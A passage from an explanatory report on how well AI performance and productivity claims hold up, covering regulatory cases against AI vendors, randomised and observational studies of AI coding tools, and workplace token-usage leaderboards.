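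Nobody has settled how much evidence is enough for a performance claim. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that regulators will ask how a company trained its model as well as how it tested it. Asking about training would help with a product like Workado's, since a list of the training texts would have warned buyers that the 98 per cent figure might not apply to them.

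### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a program that summarises patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In 2024, the Texas attorney general alleged that this rate was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled without a fine. It agreed to explain to customers what its measures mean and how it calculates them.

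Showing that an error rate is this low takes a lot of testing. If a tester checks n summaries and finds no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. To support a claim of less than one in 100,000, someone qualified would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. A company could reduce that work by having another program do the checking, but it would then have to show that the program seldom misses a severe error.

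The definition of "severe" matters as much as the number, because a company that defines it narrowly can report a very low rate while doctors find mistakes every day. The settlement sensibly required an explanation of the measure. Texas did not publish its own error rate, so the case shows that the regulator doubted the claim, but not how inaccurate the claim was.

### Claims to use AI at all

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, has pursued companies over whether they used AI as they claimed, a question that comes before how accurate the AI was. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had misstated their use of AI. Delphia had told clients that it used their personal data in machine learning to choose investments, but the SEC found that it had not.

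In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in on most orders. Three months later the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million from investors by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the charges, overseas workers completed the purchases by hand, and the actual automation rate was close to zero.

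A benchmark would not have exposed Presto's or Nate's reliance on human workers, because orders arrived correctly whether software or a person processed them. Investors needed to know how often a person had stepped in. Buyers of an AI service also have reason to ask this, because a service that depends on hidden staff may become slower or more expensive as it grows.

These cases are weak evidence of how the typical AI company behaves. Regulators have small staffs and choose cases they expect to win, so they favour statements that are easy to prove false. Most of the companies were also small, and most settled without a court testing the evidence. Few of the cases involve selective reporting of true results, although this is probably more common than inventing a product's abilities, because it is harder to detect and often legal. Regulators also would not pursue a company over a figure that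 held up when tested, as Epic's did for its revised sepsis alarm.

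## Workplace studies of productivity claims

Companies that sell AI coding tools claim that the tools make programmers faster. This claim is harder to check than a sepsis alarm, because there is no agreed measure of how much a programmer has achieved. Researchers have timed set tasks, counted changes to code and counted finished programs, and their results range from a 19 per cent slowdown to an eightfold increase. All these studies concern the fourth step from score to claim, which is whether an ability carries over to use, but some measure things much closer to that use than others.

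### Ninety-five freelancers and a toy server

GitHub sells Copilot, which began as a tool that suggests code while a programmer types. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) tested it with 95 freelancers shortly before its general release in 2022. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. The researchers asked each freelancer to write a toy web server in JavaScript and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. The program had to pass 12 tests, which the freelancers could see. Freelancers earned $160 if they finished within half an hour and $20 if they took more than two and a half hours.

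The freelancers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8 per cent less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. The confidence interval for this reduction is 21 to 89 per cent. The averages cover only the 70 people who finished, but more people dropped out of the group without Copilot, so excluding them probably didn't exaggerate Copilot's benefit.

The task is a bigger problem here than the seller's involvement. Random assignment and automatic timing make the 55.8 per cent gain believable for this server. But the job was short, participants started with almost no code, and they could stop once their work passed the tests. Nobody checked the quality of the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, notes that every later study of a broader group of programmers has found a smaller gain. A field experiment at three organisations found roughly half the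 gain, and *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a gain of about 21 per cent in a randomised trial at Google.

Peng and colleagues also asked the freelancers how much Copilot had helped them, or would have helped if they had used it. Both groups guessed 35 per cent on average, although one had used the tool and the other had only watched a one-minute video about it. The freelancers who used Copilot had apparently learned little about how much time it saved them.

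### Sixteen programmers on familiar ground

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic trial, which the nonprofit METR ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, most of which took an hour or two, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

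Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20 per cent, but jobs had taken 19 per cent longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 per cent. On a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had spent 80 minutes but had spent 119. Outside experts were further off than the developers, with economists predicting a saving of 39 per cent and machine-learning experts 38 per cent.

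The developers were quite good at predicting which jobs would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI. Customers' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that AI saves them time, even when they are experts describing their own work.

Becker and colleagues found several likely reasons for the slowdown. The developers knew their projects well, which left AI less to add. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and correcting its output. These conditions are almost the opposite of those in the Copilot experiment, so both results could be right. Becker and colleagues noted that AI might well speed up small new projects or work on unfamiliar code.

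In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant accepts that the result might have been valid at the time, but thinks people would be wrong to cite it three months later. The participant also admits to holding back important or daunting jobs for fear of having to do them without AI.

### When people refuse to work without AI

That kind of holding back soon became a serious problem. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 jobs. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less time, with a margin from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both ranges include zero.

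METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they were keeping some tasks out of the trial. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

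A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers choose which jobs to submit. Suppose all of a developer's jobs take ten hours without AI, and AI saves one hour on half of them and six hours on the other half. The average saving is 35 per cent. If the developer submits only the jobs on which AI saves one hour, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of 10 per cent.

Tasks had also become harder to time, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running and couldn't easily say how long a job had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much.

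METR has since tried a design in which no participant has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design measures how much better one model is than another, but not how much either adds to a person working alone. It also returns to a single set task, as in the Copilot experiment.

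### Faster at what?

A worker can also get faster without achieving much more. Suppose AI lets a researcher finish three day-long tasks in one day. One is important, and the other two are charts the researcher would not otherwise have bothered to make. The researcher is three times as fast, but the day's work is worth only slightly more than the important task alone.

In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers about the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed was three times as fast. The medians for value were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR (2026) had expected the figure for speed to be higher than the one for value, for the reason given in the example.

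Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could see public results of the work in two of those cases and judged both claims exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

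### An order to double output

Company records don't rely on people's memory. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, merged per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

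Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting it with the output of developers whose use had not changed. They attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and may or may not have come from AI.

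A target like this gives people a reason to split one change into several, much as the support worker in the economists' model split tickets. He et al. looked for signs of this. Splitting would make pull requests smaller, but the median grew from 35 lines to 61. AI also tends to write longer code, which may explain part of the growth. Output hardly changed when the order came out and rose only as individuals began using AI. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. This is good evidence that developers were not simply gaming the count, but He et al. say that none of it measures what the extra code was worth.

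The share of pull requests that were later reverted (undone) did not rise. That is reassuring about sudden breakages, but this measure could miss code that works today and is hard to change next year. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. AI reviewers took over much of the work. Human review can catch faults that tests miss, as METR found when maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the tests.

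The company's target didn't include any of this, or the cost of the main AI tool, which rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. That comes to about $19 per pull request, which is still less than most software companies pay an engineer for an hour.

He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, since it set no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. Starting to use AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories it raised output by 12 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This difference fits both the slowdown on mature projects in METR's first trial and the large gain with Copilot on a toy server.

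### From lines of code to finished programs

After a pull request is merged, more steps remain before anyone uses the program. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through several stages of production. Programmers write lines of code in files, save their changes in bundles called commits, and propose adding them to a project through pull requests. Developers sometimes package the project as a numbered release for people to install.

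Demirer and colleagues compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the percentage increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for tools that complete a line of code and for agents that work alongside the developer.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 |
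| Pull requests | 11 | 65 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 |

A seller could truthfully advertise any number in the last column. The one closest to what a user receives is the smallest.

Adding agents that work unsupervised brings the total increase to about 180 per cent for commits, 50 per cent for projects and 30 per cent for releases. Each total is the sum of separate estimates for the three kinds of tool, based partly on different people, so no single group of developers showed the full 180 per cent increase. The estimates also average each developer's percentage increase, which gives a lot of weight to the least active developers, who gained the most. For example, if one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55 per cent, but total commits rise by only 11 per cent.

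Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work needed at each stage, such as reviewing and testing. In their model, if output at one stage grows by a factor G and people put in the same effort as before at the next, output there grows by

(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The formula uses numbers chosen to fit the results for autocomplete. However large G becomes, the next stage can grow by at most 59 per cent. Applying the formula five times, from lines of code to releases, shows that even unlimited code would increase releases by only about 9 per cent unless something also helped with the later stages. Agents help with some of those stages, which would explain why their effect on releases is twice as large. The assumption of unchanged effort is probably too strict, since a developer who saves an hour of typing can spend it on testing.

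Demirer and colleagues then looked at app stores. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not increase. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or they may be good but undiscovered because people have limited time to spend on their phones.

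Use is also an imperfect measure of value. An app that helps 50 people with a rare disease may be worth more than a popular game. And the study misses software that companies write for themselves, which never appears in an app store or as a public release.

### Small trials and large records

METR's first trial randomly assigned when developers used AI, so it could show that AI caused the slowdown. But it had only 16 developers, and its tools were out of date within months. Demirer and colleagues studied thousands of times as many people and several generations of tools, but those people chose when to start using AI. Someone about to begin a busy project may well install a new tool first, which would make the tool appear to cause the increase in work.

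To see how large this error could be, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a popular programming tool that does not use AI. Commits rose by 23 per cent in the long run, compared with 109 per cent for interactive agents. Even if all of the 23 per cent was error, most of the effect of AI on commits would remain. A similar error could matter more for the smaller 20 per cent rise in releases, although Docker's apparent effect was also smaller at the later stages.

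In a study by He and colleagues, estimates of the average gain from adopting AI ranged from 14 to 42 per cent depending on the statistical method, and the two most cautious methods could not clearly rule out zero. The researchers are more confident that AI raised output than about how much.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. AI raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

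Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Assuming that the new code is as good and concise as the old, Kwa calculates that coding agents had still more than doubled a researcher's output, though some colleagues disagree.

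*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate from inside the company was a roughly twofold speed-up, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The twofold and eightfold figures compare different periods, so they are not rival estimates. A doubling in the pace of research would be extraordinary, but a reader who saw only the eightfold figure would expect far more.

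### Tokens as a target

Some companies have measured how much AI their staff use, which is easier than measuring what they achieve with it. The usual unit is the token, a piece of text about four characters long. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which ranked the company's more than 85,000 workers by tokens used and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. According to The Decoder, some left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard came down after the press reported on it.

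Meta's management had not ordered the leaderboard, and no bonus depended on it, but status was evidently enough to motivate some people. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Amazon had told staff token use would not affect their performance reviews, but that several employees feared managers were watching it anyway. An engineer at Microsoft, which also had a leaderboard, admitted to using extra tokens to avoid looking like a light user, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

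Tokens cost money, so rewarding employees for using them rewards spending rather than output. Token use is also much easier to inflate than pull requests, because an engineer can leave an agent running overnight without anyone's approval, while a pull request has to pass some kind of review before it counts. This may be why He and colleagues found so little gaming at a company with an explicit pull request target, while employees elsewhere gamed a token leaderboard that carried no reward.

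These cases rest on news reports and a few unnamed employees, so they do not show how common the padding was. Counting tokens may have some use when a team is starting to use AI. DORA, a research programme at Google, argues that a leaderboard can prompt hesitant developers to try the tools, and that a team cannot benefit from AI it never uses. A manager could get that benefit by checking whether each person has tried the tools, without ranking anyone by how much they use them.
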